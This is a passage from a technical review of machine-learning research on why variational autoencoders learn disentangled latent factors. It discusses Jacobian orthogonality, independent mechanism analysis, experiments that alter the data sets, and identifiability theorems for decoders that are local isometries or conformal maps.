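The average could also be diagonal because off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ cancel those of the curvature term. To derive disentanglement, Allen assumes that both terms are diagonal at every code near the posterior mean. The measurements support this assumption better for JᵀJ than for curvature. In VAEs with diagonal posteriors trained on dSprites, JᵀJ was visibly closer to diagonal. On celebrity photographs, JᵀJ had a diagonal structure among the active latents, while the curvature term showed little structure. Allen suspects that estimating the curvature term well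 would take more samples.

### Is a locally linear decoder too simple?

Bhowal, Soni and Rambhatla (2024), in *Why do Variational Autoencoders Really Promote Disentanglement?*, object that the earlier explanations rely on a linear approximation of the decoder around each image, whereas practical decoders depend on their nonlinearity. They model the decoder near an image as f(Az), where A is a matrix and f is a nonlinear function. They adapt Rolínek and colleagues' optimisation to this model and find that the columns of A are orthogonal at the minimum.

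This result is about A, not the decoder's Jacobian. Bhowal and colleagues acknowledge that A's columns generally don't stay orthogonal after f. For example, let A have the orthogonal columns (1, 1) and (1, −1), and let f double the first coordinate. The Jacobian's columns are then (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose dot product is 3.

Allen's more basic objection is that the division into a linear and a nonlinear part is not well defined. For any invertible matrix B, we can replace A with BA and let f begin by undoing B, which leaves the decoder unchanged. If A has independent columns, we can always choose B so that the columns of BA are orthogonal, even if those of A are not. By contrast, the decoder's Jacobian is the same however we write the function, and its singular value decomposition is unique up to order and sign when the singular values differ.

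Bhowal and colleagues also measured how well each local model fits trained decoders. For an ordinary VAE on dSprites, the error was 0.469 with a linear model and 0.417 with one nonlinearity. The nonlinear model had the lower error in 11 of 12 combinations of data set and method. The exception was the β-VAE on MPI3D, where the nonlinear model's error was 0.804 and the linear model's was 0.524. In a separate comparison, the nonlinear model improved on Rolínek and colleagues' linearisation by about 0.2% to 9%. Modest improvements are unsurprising because the added nonlinearity gives the model more freedom to fit. These results confirm that real decoders curve within the range of the noise, but don't show that the curvature overturns the preference for orthogonal columns.

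In each of four data sets, the columns of A were closer to orthogonal for methods with higher MIG. Each comparison includes only the ordinary VAE, the β-VAE and β-TCVAE. Their objectives differ, so something other than orthogonality could have raised the scores.

### Independent mechanisms

The penalty favors orthogonal columns in the decoder's Jacobian. This helps to find the factors only if the factors' own effects on the data are roughly orthogonal. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) had already proposed this assumption about the data for nonlinear ICA, without reference to VAEs.

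Gresele and colleagues illustrate the idea with a party at which several people talk at once and microphones record the mixture. Each speaker's position in the room affects the recordings, and they assume that nobody arranged these positions to suit one another or the microphones. This kind of independence comes from the principle in causal inference that the separate parts of a process that generates data contain no information about each other. It is different from statistical independence.

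To turn the idea into mathematics, they use a property of high-dimensional spaces: two directions chosen at random are almost always close to a right angle. They therefore require the influences, which are the columns of the Jacobian, to be exactly orthogonal everywhere. They measure violations with the independent-mechanism contrast:

contrast = Σⱼ log ‖cⱼ‖ − log |det J|

By Hadamard's inequality, the contrast is zero exactly when the columns are orthogonal. Rescaling one source multiplies its column and the determinant by the same factor, so the contrast doesn't change. The contrast can also be zero when the columns vary in length. For example, the map from polar coordinates (r, θ) to a point in the plane has a Jacobian with columns of lengths 1 and r and determinant r, so the contrast is zero everywhere.

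Gresele and colleagues proved that Darmois's construction, which produces independent but mixed components, has a positive contrast whenever some of the observed variables depend on each other. They then trained networks to learn the construction for 1,000 random mixtures of two sources, and the contrast was clearly above zero every time. These results exclude a known false solution, but they don't prove that only the true factors remain.

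Their definition requires as many observed variables as sources. In *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023), Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues extended it to data with more observed variables than sources, such as images, by replacing log |det J| with ½ log det JᵀJ. They also proved a version of the claim about random directions. If the columns of J are drawn independently and without a preferred direction, the probability that the contrast is close to zero approaches 1 as the number of pixels grows. In a 64-by-64-pixel image, two such columns would typically be within about one degree of a right angle.

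However, real factors do not change an image in random directions. Suppose a program draws a square from the position of its lower left corner and the length of its sides. Moving the corner to the right brightens pixels along the right edge and darkens them along the left. Lengthening the sides brightens pixels along the right and top edges. Both changes affect the right edge, so their columns in the Jacobian meet at 60 degrees, however many pixels the image has. If the program uses the square's centre instead of its corner, the columns for position and size are orthogonal. Whether the orthogonality assumption holds therefore depends on how the process that made the images defines its factors.

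### When the decoder noise vanishes

Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, connected this contrast to the VAE objective. They studied what happens as the decoder's noise variance σ² approaches zero, under these assumptions:

- The latents are independent under the prior. They share a smooth density that is positive everywhere, and its logarithm is concave with bounded second and third derivatives.
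- The encoder is a diagonal Gaussian, and the decoder adds Gaussian noise of equal variance to every output.
- The encoder is flexible enough to give every observation its best posterior.
- Observations have as many dimensions as the code. The decoder is invertible, and both it and its inverse have bounded first and second derivatives.

Their first result is that the best encoder inverts the decoder as σ approaches 0, a property they call self-consistency. The posterior mean approaches the code from which the decoder produces x, with an error of order σ, and the posterior variances shrink in proportion to σ². Earlier analyses had assumed self-consistency without proof.

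Their main theorem states that for the best encoder,

ELBO(x) = log p(x) − contrast + an error of order σ²

As σ² falls to zero, the noise in the code vanishes but the contrast doesn't, because the exact posterior and its diagonal approximation shrink together and the divergence between them depends on their shapes. For the rotated three-pixel decoder, the penalty derived above rises from 0.20 nats at σ² = 1 to 0.22 in the limit, which is exactly the decoder's contrast in Ghosh and colleagues' version. The approximate derivation therefore gives the same limit, and it also applies when there are more pixels than latents.

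Reizinger and colleagues tested both results. To test self-consistency, they trained VAEs on artificial data with 20 seeds at each of five noise levels, from σ² = 0.1 to 0.00001. The variances shrank at the predicted rate. The means also converged, but not at exactly the predicted rate, perhaps because small noise makes training harder. To test the theorem, they fixed a decoder with non-orthogonal columns and trained only the encoder, with five seeds per noise level. As the noise fell, the ELBO approached the log-likelihood minus the contrast.

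They then tested whether the VAE recovers the factors, using the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the average correlation between each factor and its matching latent. They mixed three uniform factors using maps that preserve angles, so the columns of the true Jacobian were orthogonal. Lower noise reduced the contrast and raised the MCC. They then added a linear map that made the columns less orthogonal. Across 100 runs with different seeds, the MCC fell as the contrast of the mixture increased.

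On images of simple shapes with four factors, the best ordinary VAE reached correlations of 0.996 for horizontal position, 0.989 for vertical position, 0.989 for colour and 0.933 for size. MCC rose during training as the contrast fell. The conditions were favourable, because the researchers left out shape and rotation, gave the model a prior from the same family as the true factors, and chose images whose factors others had found to be roughly orthogonal. They suggest that this choice of images probably explains their success. The theorem also doesn't cover these experiments, because their uniform and beta priors are zero outside an interval and there are far more pixels than latents.

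The theorem extends to the β-VAE when βσ² approaches zero. Raising β at a fixed σ² moves the model away from this limit, yet β-VAEs often disentangle better with β above 1. Reizinger and colleagues leave open whether their limit describes common practice. The penalty formula partly reconciles the theorem with the better results at higher β, because for a fixed decoder the penalty grows with β until the noise becomes large.

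Allen argues that three errors invalidate the proof of the main theorem. The first is the inequality |‖a‖² − ‖b‖²| ≤ ‖a − b‖², which fails for a = 3 and b = 2, where the left side is 5 and the right side is 1. The second is a later step that expands a squared distance without its cross term. The third is that the proof drops a bound on the decoder's second and higher derivatives without justification.

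The first two errors are real but seem repairable. A factor of 2 makes up for the missing cross term, and the first inequality becomes correct if its right-hand side is ‖a − b‖·(‖a‖ + ‖b‖). In the proof, a and b shrink in proportion to σ and their difference in proportion to σ², so the resulting error in the ELBO should still vanish, though perhaps more slowly than the theorem states. The third objection is harder to assess because Reizinger and colleagues do assume bounded first and second derivatives. The fixed-decoder experiment also supports the limit itself, regardless of the proof's faults.

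## How the data set decides which directions are learned (2019–2023)

The ELBO favours decoders whose Jacobian has orthogonal columns, but those columns can be orthogonal without matching any of the factors. With a linear decoder, the latents align with the principal directions of the data. A nonlinear decoder is approximately linear only over the small region of latent space that the noise in one code covers, so the relevant directions are those in which images vary within such a region.

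Zietlow and colleagues illustrated the difference with a cloud of points in a plane, made up of small clusters whose principal directions differed from those of the whole cloud. A linear VAE aligned its latents with the principal directions of the whole cloud, as PCA does, while a nonlinear VAE aligned them with those of the clusters. They argued that VAEs do well on the standard benchmarks because the factors there happen to line up with the local principal directions. If so, changing the local directions should ruin disentanglement even if the factors stay the same.

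Such a change can be very small. Suppose two independent factors a and b, each with variance 1, generate images of three pixels. The first pixel equals a, the second equals 0.9b, and the third is constant. The factors' effects are orthogonal and differ in length, so the favoured axes match the factors. Now set the third pixel to 0.1·sin(10(a + b)). It never exceeds 0.1, and its variance over the whole data set is about 0.005. But its derivative with respect to each factor reaches 1, and at those points the Jacobian's columns are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 0.9, 1), with an angle of 58 degrees between them. To make the columns orthogonal at such a point, a model has to turn its axes about 42 degrees away from the factors. The sine term matters only if the noise in the code is too narrow to average it out.

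### The same factors in slightly altered images

Zietlow and colleagues used a neural network to find the alteration. They first trained β-VAEs on the original images with several seeds and picked the runs with the highest MIG (disentangled) and the lowest (entangled). They froze both encoders and kept feeding them the original images, so the codes stayed fixed. A separate network compressed each image's factor values to a single number and used that number to produce a faint pattern to add to the image. They trained this network to make the altered images easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled one, while both decoders went on learning. For Shapes3D, using four models of each kind gave a better result than using one of each.

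The pattern changes each pixel by at most 0.1 on dSprites and 0.175 on Shapes3D, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every image keeps its factor values, and the factors remain independent.

They then trained new models on the original and altered images, with ten seeds each and as many latents as factors. The methods were β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, SlowVAE and, for comparison, permutation contrastive learning (PCL). SlowVAE learns from successive images and assumes that few factors change much between them, which makes its factors identifiable in theory. PCL, a method from nonlinear ICA, also uses the order of images in time. It trains a classifier to distinguish real pairs of successive images from shuffled ones, and has neither a decoder nor a posterior. As a control, they replaced the pattern with random noise of the same maximum size in every pixel. The table gives the MIG scores.

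| Method | dSprites, original | dSprites, altered | dSprites, noise | Shapes3D, original | Shapes3D, altered | Shapes3D, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 ± 0.08 | 0.07 ± 0.09 | 0.14 ± 0.07 | 0.60 ± 0.31 | 0.09 ± 0.14 | 0.66 ± 0.05 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 ± 0.11 | 0.20 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 | 0.27 ± 0.18 | 0.07 ± 0.05 | 0.33 ± 0.20 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 ± 0.08 | 0.14 ± 0.10 | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.58 ± 0.20 | 0.24 ± 0.16 | 0.60 ± 0.11 |
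| SlowVAE | 0.39 ± 0.08 | 0.27 ± 0.08 | 0.37 ± 0.09 | 0.53 ± 0.19 | 0.13 ± 0.08 | 0.60 ± 0.10 |
| PCL | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.24 ± 0.07 | 0.24 ± 0.07 | 0.44 ± 0.06 | 0.47 ± 0.08 | 0.40 ± 0.07 |

On Shapes3D, all four VAEs lost more than half their score on the altered images and none of it under random noise. The β-VAE fell almost to the 0.06 that a plain autoencoder, whose axes are arbitrary, scored on the original images. DCI disentanglement fell less, from 0.73 to 0.43 for the β-VAE, so the models still separated some of the factors.

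The dSprites result is weaker. FactorVAE's drop from 0.27 to 0.20 is small compared with the variation between its ten runs, and random noise lowered its score more than the pattern did. Noise also accounts for more than half of the β-VAE's drop. Zietlow and colleagues explain that dSprites images differ little from one another, so noise can hide the less important factors, such as rotation.

PCL's scores stayed stable, so the altered images still contain the information needed to recover the factors about as well as before. SlowVAE also gets information about time, but its score on Shapes3D fell from 0.53 to 0.13, so this information didn't protect a model that also had a VAE's objective.

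The network learned its pattern by training against disentangled β-VAEs, so the β-VAE's failure is partly by design. The failures of the other three VAEs are more informative because the network never trained against them. Zietlow and colleagues varied each method's main setting on Shapes3D, and the altered images mostly remained hard to disentangle. Scores recovered somewhat under much stronger regularisation, but only once models began to lose latents they needed. The researchers discarded runs with fewer active latents than factors.

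The entangled models trained on the original Shapes3D images resembled one another. In the four that Zietlow and colleagues display, two latents together encode wall colour and scene orientation. The angle in the plane of the two latents represents colour, and the distance from the centre represents orientation. This arrangement may arise partly because hues, like angles, form a circle, which fits into a plane but not onto a single latent. The added pattern thus strengthened an alternative that some runs had already found on the original images.

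### Overlap between posteriors

The noise in the code determines how large a "local" region is. In *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) described the effect of this noise in terms of overlap between the posteriors of different images. With too little overlap, the decoder can use the code as a lookup table, in which neighbouring entries need not belong to similar images, while too much overlap leaves little information in the code about which image produced it. Between these extremes, the model performs best when similar images have neighbouring codes, as Burgess and colleagues had argued.

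Mathieu and colleagues showed that β acts mainly on this overlap. For a Gaussian prior and encoder, if we stretch the latents by a factor of √β, the β-VAE objective becomes

ELBO_β(x) = ELBO(x) + ((β − 1)/2) · log det Σ(x) + constant

where Σ(x) is the encoder's covariance after the stretching. For β above 1, the added term rewards wider posteriors. It doesn't depend on the posterior means or on how the latents are rotated, so it cannot by itself favour the factors. This also explains why a very large β can hurt. Mathieu and colleagues acknowledge that with a diagonal posterior, β can still strengthen the preference for particular axes.

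Overlap is related to the mutual information between image and code but is not determined by it. Mathieu and colleagues give the example of an encoder that draws from the prior with some probability and otherwise from a tiny ball around the mean. Changing this probability can give almost any amount of mutual information, but each posterior overlaps almost equally with all the others, so nothing encourages similar images to have neighbouring codes. The posterior's width and shape therefore matter as well as the amount of information it transmits, which may be one reason the role of mutual information has been hard to settle.

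Mathieu and colleagues also tested other priors on dSprites, averaging 100 networks per setting. With the standard prior, raising β did not improve the FactorVAE score, unlike in Rolínek and colleagues' experiment. Gaussian priors with a different variance for each latent scored better, especially when the model learned the variances. Mathieu and colleagues attribute this gain to breaking the prior's rotational symmetry. However, a diagonal encoder and a flexible decoder can compensate for rescaling each latent, so unequal prior variances leave the best achievable objective unchanged. The gain more likely came from how training proceeded. The rescaling argument does not apply to their other successful prior, a product of heavy-tailed Student-t distributions, because rescaling cannot turn it into a Gaussian.

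### When pixel distance follows factor distance

If overlap places similar images together, the reconstruction loss determines which images count as similar. *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (Michlo, Klein and James, 2022) calls the loss between two images their perceived distance. For a Gaussian decoder, this distance is the mean squared difference between their pixels.

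Michlo and colleagues changed one factor at a time in the benchmark images and compared perceived distances with distances between factor values. The two usually grew together. For example, the further a shape moves, the fewer of its original pixels it still covers. In trained β-VAEs, the distances between posterior means and between reconstructions followed the same pattern. Cars3D was an exception, since some images with distant factor values were close in pixels. They suggest that this may explain the generally lower scores on that data set.

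Average distances also matched the order in which Burgess and colleagues' model had learned the dSprites factors. The average distance was 0.058 when vertical position changed, 0.056 for horizontal position, 0.025 for size, 0.021 for shape and 0.017 for rotation.

To test the explanation, Michlo and colleagues built XYSquares, a data set in which moving a square a short way changes the image as much as moving it a long way. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and contains a red, a green and a blue square, each 8 pixels wide. Each square moves on a grid of 8 by 8 positions that do not overlap, which gives six factors and 262,144 images. Moving one square to any other position changes exactly 128 of the image's 12,288 colour values. Shuffling the 64 positions would leave every pixel distance the same, so these distances contain no information about rows and columns.

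Michlo and colleagues trained β-VAEs and a weakly supervised method, Ada-GVAE, which learns from pairs of images that usually share some factor values. For each method and data set, they tried eight values of β and two latent-space sizes, with one run per setting. Even the best runs on XYSquares scored far below those on dSprites, Shapes3D, Cars3D and SmallNORB. Ada-GVAE also failed on XYSquares, although its pairs provide some information about the factors.

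They then moved the grid positions closer together, keeping eight values per factor. The number of colour values that change when one square moves horizontally is easy to calculate:

| Grid spacing | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 128 | 128 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| 4 pixels | 64 | 128 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| 2 pixels | 32 | 64 | 96 | 128 | 128 |
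| 1 pixel | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 | 112 |

Over five runs per setting, disentanglement improved as the spacing shrank. The factors and their independence did not change, so only the relation between factor values and pixels can explain the improvement.

Finally, they returned to the original XYSquares images and added a second term to the loss, which compares blurred versions of the image and its reconstruction, with a blur 63 pixels wide. After blurring, even squares on opposite sides of the image overlap, so the distance between two images depends on how far apart their squares are. Disentanglement improved markedly for both methods. Blurring is a linear operation B, so the new loss favours columns of the decoder's Jacobian that are orthogonal under the weights I + αBᵀB, where α is the weight of the added term. Whether two factors have orthogonal effects therefore depends on the loss as well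 as the images.

Two images that differ in one factor are usually closer than two random images. Michlo and colleagues take this as evidence that the factors are the directions that minimise reconstruction errors. This argument is less convincing than their others, because random pairs usually differ in several factors and so would be further apart in almost any data set. The pattern also holds in XYSquares, where the average distance is 0.0104 for pairs that differ in one factor and 0.0308 for random pairs, yet the VAEs failed to disentangle its factors.

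Michlo and colleagues acknowledge that distances can't determine the latent axes, since rotating the codes leaves the distances unchanged. Determining the axes still requires the diagonal posterior and effects of unequal strength.

### Variance against independence

In both sets of experiments, the scores changed even though the factors stayed independent. Independence alone gives no reason to expect this, but the way the images vary does.

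Data determine the learned directions less decisively when their factors are dependent. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 models, many of them on versions of dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D in which two factors were correlated. In one version of Shapes3D, object size and viewing angle were strongly correlated, and even the model with the highest DCI score out of 180 mixed both factors in each of two latents. One latent followed the direction in which size and angle increased together, and the other followed the smaller variation perpendicular to it.

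PCA would choose the same directions. If two factors with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 have equally strong, orthogonal effects on the image, the variance is 1.8 along their normalised sum and 0.2 along their difference. The sum and the difference are also uncorrelated, so a search for independent latents would find these directions too. Träuble and colleagues prove that when the factors are dependent and the prior's latents are independent, a model can match the data distribution only if its latents are entangled. Variance and independence therefore both predict the same result here. Zietlow and colleagues' altered images distinguish the two explanations better, because the factors there are independent and only the local variation favours other directions.

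### Two readings of the failures

These experiments can be read as showing that VAEs do not really disentangle. Michlo and colleagues call disentanglement "largely accidental", since the objective does not refer to the factors, which people choose. A researcher could describe the same colours by their red, green and blue values or by hue, saturation and brightness, and a VAE cannot match both descriptions. The researchers who added the blur that improved disentanglement on XYSquares also knew that position was the factor they wanted.

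The other reading is that VAEs disentangle only when the factors coincide with the directions that the loss and the local variation favour, as they happen to in the benchmarks. Simon and colleagues take this view, attributing the frequent success of VAEs on synthetic data to data sets that satisfy the assumptions of their theorem.

The second reading explains more of the evidence, because it accounts for both the failures and the recovery when Michlo and colleagues brought the squares closer together or blurred the loss. It also agrees with Locatello and colleagues' conclusion that success requires a bias in the model that suits the data. But the benchmarks meet the condition only roughly. On unaltered dSprites, no method in Zietlow and colleagues' table averaged a MIG above 0.39, and on Shapes3D the β-VAE's score varied by 0.31 between seeds. Someone with unlabelled data also cannot check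 the condition, because it refers to the unknown factors, so for them the two readings have much the same practical consequence.

Zietlow and colleagues left open whether real data have a suitable local structure. Colour in photographs is a favourable case because its uncorrelated directions are well known: brightness, red against green, and blue against yellow. Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* that a VAE with three latent channels (each a grid of latents covering the image) learned approximately these directions. A plain autoencoder did too, although it has no diagonal posterior to favour particular axes, so the posterior may not be the cause. In models with more channels, including those used in current image generators, single channels usually mixed the colour directions, and large changes to a channel also altered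 edges and textures.

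## What independent factors require beyond orthogonal columns (2021–2026)

If the factors of a data set are independent and their effects on the images are orthogonal, the true decoder incurs no penalty for non-orthogonal Jacobian columns. But some other decoders with orthogonal columns produce the same images from different independent latents, and the penalty does not distinguish them from the true one. Since 2021, several groups have proposed extra conditions that exclude these decoders, but the groups disagree about how much is needed.

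### One data set, two orthogonal decoders

Take data points (x₁, x₂) in a plane whose coordinates are independent standard normal variables. The simplest decoder is d(z) = (z₁, z₂), whose Jacobian is the identity matrix. The Box–Muller method, a standard way to generate normal random numbers, produces the same distribution from a radius r and an angle θ:

x₁ = r·cos θ  x₂ = r·sin θ

Here θ is uniform between 0 and 2π, and r is independent of θ, with density r·exp(−r²/2). These are polar coordinates, so the Jacobian's columns are again orthogonal everywhere, with lengths 1 and r.

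Radius and angle aren't normally distributed, but a decoder can first stretch each normal latent separately to give it the required distribution. This changes the lengths of the Jacobian's columns but keeps them orthogonal. A VAE with a standard normal prior can therefore represent both decoders. Both have the same likelihood and orthogonal columns, but changing the radius latent generally changes both x₁ and x₂.

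The first decoder's latents were already ambiguous because its two singular values are equal, so any rotation of the latents also gives orthogonal columns. If we double x₁, the singular values become 2 and 1, and the radius-and-angle decoder becomes (2r·cos θ, r·sin θ). The dot product of its columns is now −3r·sin θ·cos θ, and at θ = 45° the angle between them is about 127 degrees. In this case, unequal singular values rule out the radius-and-angle decoder as an alternative.

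Independent latents and orthogonal Jacobian columns don't guarantee disentanglement in general. Suppose the data are points in space whose distribution is the same in every direction. We can generate them from an independent radius, latitude and longitude. The Jacobian's three columns then point outwards, north and east. Their lengths are 1, r and r times the cosine of the latitude, which are all different at almost every point. If we measure latitude and longitude from another pole, the new latents are also independent and have orthogonal columns, but the new latitude depends on both the old latitude and the old longitude. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, proved that decoders of this kind exist for every rotationally symmetric distribution with a smooth density, in any number of dimensions.

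### Allen's definition and its two conditions

In these examples, the length of one column depends on another latent. For instance, the angle's column gets longer as the radius increases. *Unpicking Data at the Seams* (Allen, 2024; extended in a 2026 revision) connects these column lengths to the density of the data.

Leave out the pixel noise, so that the decoder's outputs form a curved surface with one dimension per latent. A tiny box of codes maps to a tiny box on this surface, and the decoder multiplies its volume by the product of the singular values. The density on the surface is therefore

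p(d(z)) = Πᵢ pᵢ(zᵢ) / sᵢ(z)

where pᵢ is the prior density of latent i. This formula requires only that the latents are independent and that different codes give different outputs. With radius and angle, the two factors are r·exp(−r²/2) and 1/(2πr). Their product is the density of two standard normals, as it should be. But the second factor, which describes how densely the points lie along a circle, depends on the radius as well as the angle.

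Allen's definition of disentanglement rules this out. If we vary one latent and fix the others, the output traces a curve, and a coordinate uᵢ measures the distance along it. The density is disentangled if it is a product of one-dimensional densities fᵢ(uᵢ), where each fᵢ comes from carrying the prior of latent i along its curve, and if the coordinates uᵢ are independent. Allen's main theorem states that this holds exactly when the decoder satisfies two conditions almost everywhere:

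- C1: the Jacobian is axis-aligned, so its right singular vectors are the latent axes.
- C2: each singular value sᵢ depends only on its own latent zᵢ.

The proof that C1 and C2 are sufficient uses the distance the output travels along a curve as one latent zᵢ changes. Under C1, the output moves in the direction of the left singular vector uᵢ at speed sᵢ. Under C2, that speed does not depend on the other latents, so the distance is an increasing function of zᵢ alone. Because the latents are independent, the distances are too, and each factor pᵢ/sᵢ is the density of one distance.

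For the converse, suppose the density is disentangled. The density along latent i's curve is pᵢ(zᵢ)/‖cᵢ‖, because the output moves along the curve at speed ‖cᵢ‖, the length of column i. The product of these densities must equal the density on the surface, so the product of the column lengths equals the product of the singular values. Hadamard's inequality holds with equality only if the columns are orthogonal, which gives C1. Each ‖cᵢ‖ is then a singular value sᵢ, which can depend only on zᵢ because factor i can depend only on zᵢ.

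Much of this follows from the definition, which already requires each factor of the density to involve a single latent. The need for C2 was still easy to overlook. In *Disentangling Disentanglement*, a summary of the 2024 version, Allen argued that orthogonal columns alone make the density split into independent components. That argument fails when the latents are a radius and an angle, because the columns are orthogonal but the factor assigned to the angle changes with the radius.

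### Does a diagonal posterior favour C2?

Allen derives C2 from the curvature term in the exact formula for the posterior covariance. When the columns are orthogonal, the rate at which sᵢ changes with another latent zⱼ is the component of ∂²d/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ in the direction uᵢ. Near the posterior mean μ of a well-reconstructed image, the reconstruction error x − d(z) is approximately −J(z − μ), which lies in the span of the directions uᵢ. If the curvature term is diagonal at every code near μ, the mixed derivatives have no components in that span, so C2 holds to first order.

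A diagonal posterior, however, constrains only the average of the curvature term over the posterior, where the errors at μ + ε and μ − ε cancel because they have opposite signs. At leading order, the ELBO therefore favors orthogonal columns but not C2. C2 depends on Allen's assumption that the curvature term is diagonal at each code separately.

### When the factors are unique

A second theorem concerns whether two decoders can satisfy both conditions and generate the same density from different latents. Under C1 and C2, the logarithm of the density is a sum of functions of one coordinate each, so its mixed second derivatives are zero. The matrix of second derivatives along the surface is therefore diagonal in the directions in which the latents move the output. This matrix depends only on the density, so if its eigenvalues are all different at almost every point, the density determines those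 directions up to order and sign.

For a VAE, the full statement has these assumptions:

- The true decoder turns independent standard normal factors into data, and it satisfies C1 and C2.
- The learned decoder also satisfies C1 and C2 and gives the same density on the same surface.
- The eigenvalues are different almost everywhere.

The learned latents then equal the factors up to order and sign. If the factors have other distributions, the latents equal them up to order, sign and a rescaling of each factor.

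For two standard normals the eigenvalues are −1 and −1, so the theorem correctly gives no guarantee. If we double x₁, they become −1/4 and −1, and the theorem applies. But its last assumption also excludes some data whose factors can be recovered. Data spread evenly over a flat rectangle have a constant density, so every second derivative is zero and the eigenvalues are equal everywhere. Linear ICA can still recover the two factors, since uniform variables aren't Gaussian. ICA uses the whole distribution, including the rectangle's edges, whereas Allen's argument uses only second derivatives at each point.

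### C1 and C2 require a flat surface

Together, C1 and C2 make JᵀJ diagonal with entries sᵢ(zᵢ)². If we replace each latent zᵢ by the distance uᵢ that it moves the output, JᵀJ becomes the identity matrix, so a small step in any direction moves the output by the length of the step. The decoder is then a local isometry, which can bend latent space the way we can roll up a sheet of paper, but can't stretch it.

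This brings Allen's result close to an earlier one by Horan, Richardson and Weiss. In *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* (2021), they proved that independent factors can be recovered from unlabelled data if the decoder is a local isometry and the factors are non-Gaussian. They also found that a spectral method that optimised both properties consistently recovered the factors on many different surfaces, while baseline deep autoencoders did not.

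The two theorems concern the same decoders, up to a rescaling of each latent, but allow different factors. Horan and colleagues' theorem covers factors distributed uniformly over a rectangle, and Allen's covers normal factors whose effects have different strengths.

Ordinary image factors violate the flatness condition. One example is a white square with sides a pixels long and edges blurred over one pixel. Moving it sideways changes the pixels along two edges, so the column for horizontal position has length √(2a), ignoring the corners. Enlarging the square about its centre moves all four edges by half as much, so the column for size has length √a.

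| Side of the square | Length of position column | Length of size column |
|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 18 pixels | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 32 pixels | 8.0 | 5.7 |

C2 allows the size column, but not the position column, to vary with size. Rescaling the position latent alone cannot remove the position column's dependence on size.

A different pair of latents would not help either. The Gaussian curvature of a surface doesn't depend on the coordinates, and it is zero for any surface that is locally isometric to a plane. The images of squares with varying size and horizontal position form a surface with curvature 1/(2a³). Since this is never zero, no decoder for these images satisfies C1 and C2. By Allen's definition, the images can't be disentangled, even by a model with one perfect latent for size and another for position.

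Allen says that the theorem allows changes of scale, rotation and colour. That is true of each factor alone, but scale and position together violate C2. Brightness and size together also violate it, because brightening a large shape changes more pixels than brightening a small one.

This definition of disentanglement is therefore stricter than the usual one, in which each latent corresponds to one factor. VAEs can also learn factors that violate the definition, as Reizinger and colleagues' best model did with size and position. This is easier to explain if the ELBO favours C1 but hardly depends on C2.

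A weaker definition can apply to curved surfaces. Cunningham (2026), in *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*, requires only that the density split into independent directions to second order at a single point. The test uses the second derivatives of the log density, as Allen's does, and subtracts a third of the Ricci curvature to correct for how volume changes on a curved surface.

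When we apply this to the squares, with size and position independent and uniform, the resulting matrix is diagonal in the directions of size and position, with entries 4/(3a³) and −2/(3a³). Because these entries differ, the test identifies both factors at every point, even though C2 fails. However, the definition is local, so directions found separately at neighbouring images may not combine into latents that work for the whole data set.

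Another way to relax the condition is to allow small violations. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2025) proves that independent factors can be recovered approximately when the decoder is close to a local isometry. This result helps if column lengths vary slightly, but it is less useful for the squares, where the position column doubles in length between the smallest and largest shapes in the table.

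### Conformal maps and orthogonal coordinates

Buchholz and colleagues studied two larger classes of decoders. A conformal map preserves angles, so at each code the columns of its Jacobian are orthogonal and equally long, but their length may change from one code to another. The Jacobian columns of an orthogonal coordinate transformation must also be orthogonal, but they may differ in length at the same code.

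They proved that the factors are identifiable when the decoder is a conformal map. With three or more independent factors, at most one of them Gaussian, two conformal decoders that give the same data can differ only in the order and signs of the latents, a shift and a common scale. With two factors, their main theorem also requires each factor to range over a bounded interval, with a density bounded above and away from zero.

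The proof for three or more factors relies on a theorem by Joseph Liouville. If two conformal decoders f and g produce the same surface, the map f⁻¹∘g from g's latent space to f's is also conformal. Liouville showed that in three or more dimensions such maps can only shift, rotate, scale and invert space (inversion exchanges the inside and outside of a sphere). Requiring independent factors rules out inversions, which reduces the problem to the one that linear ICA solves.

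The squares belong to this class. If we measure size by a/√2 instead of a, the columns for size, horizontal position and vertical position all have length √(2a). The decoder for these three factors is therefore conformal, apart from the small effect of the corners. If the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian, they are identifiable by Buchholz and colleagues' theorem, although they can't be disentangled under Allen's definition.

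When all columns have the same length, orthogonality doesn't determine the axes. The factors in this theorem are identifiable even then, because the shape of their distributions determines the axes. A VAE with a normal prior could still benefit, because it has to stretch its latents unevenly to produce factors that aren't normal. For a uniform factor, the stretching is strong near the middle of the latent's range and weak at the ends. The columns then have different lengths at most codes, so the diagonal posterior favors one set of axes.

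The same stretching shows how restricting the decoder avoids Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem. If the two positions in their construction for two uniform position factors have orthogonal and equally strong effects on the image, the columns of the entangled decoder's Jacobian meet at 72 degrees for the shape at h = 0.2 and v = 0.6. The entangled decoder gives the same data, but it isn't in the class of decoders with orthogonal columns.

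Buchholz and colleagues couldn't prove that orthogonal columns exclude every alternative. The class of maps with orthogonal columns is much larger than the class of conformal maps. With four factors, for example, we can apply any two-dimensional conformal map to the first pair and a different one to the second. The class also contains the radius-and-angle decoders, which are counterexamples. Buchholz and colleagues regard these as exceptional because they require rotationally symmetric data and break down at zero radius, where the angle has no effect.

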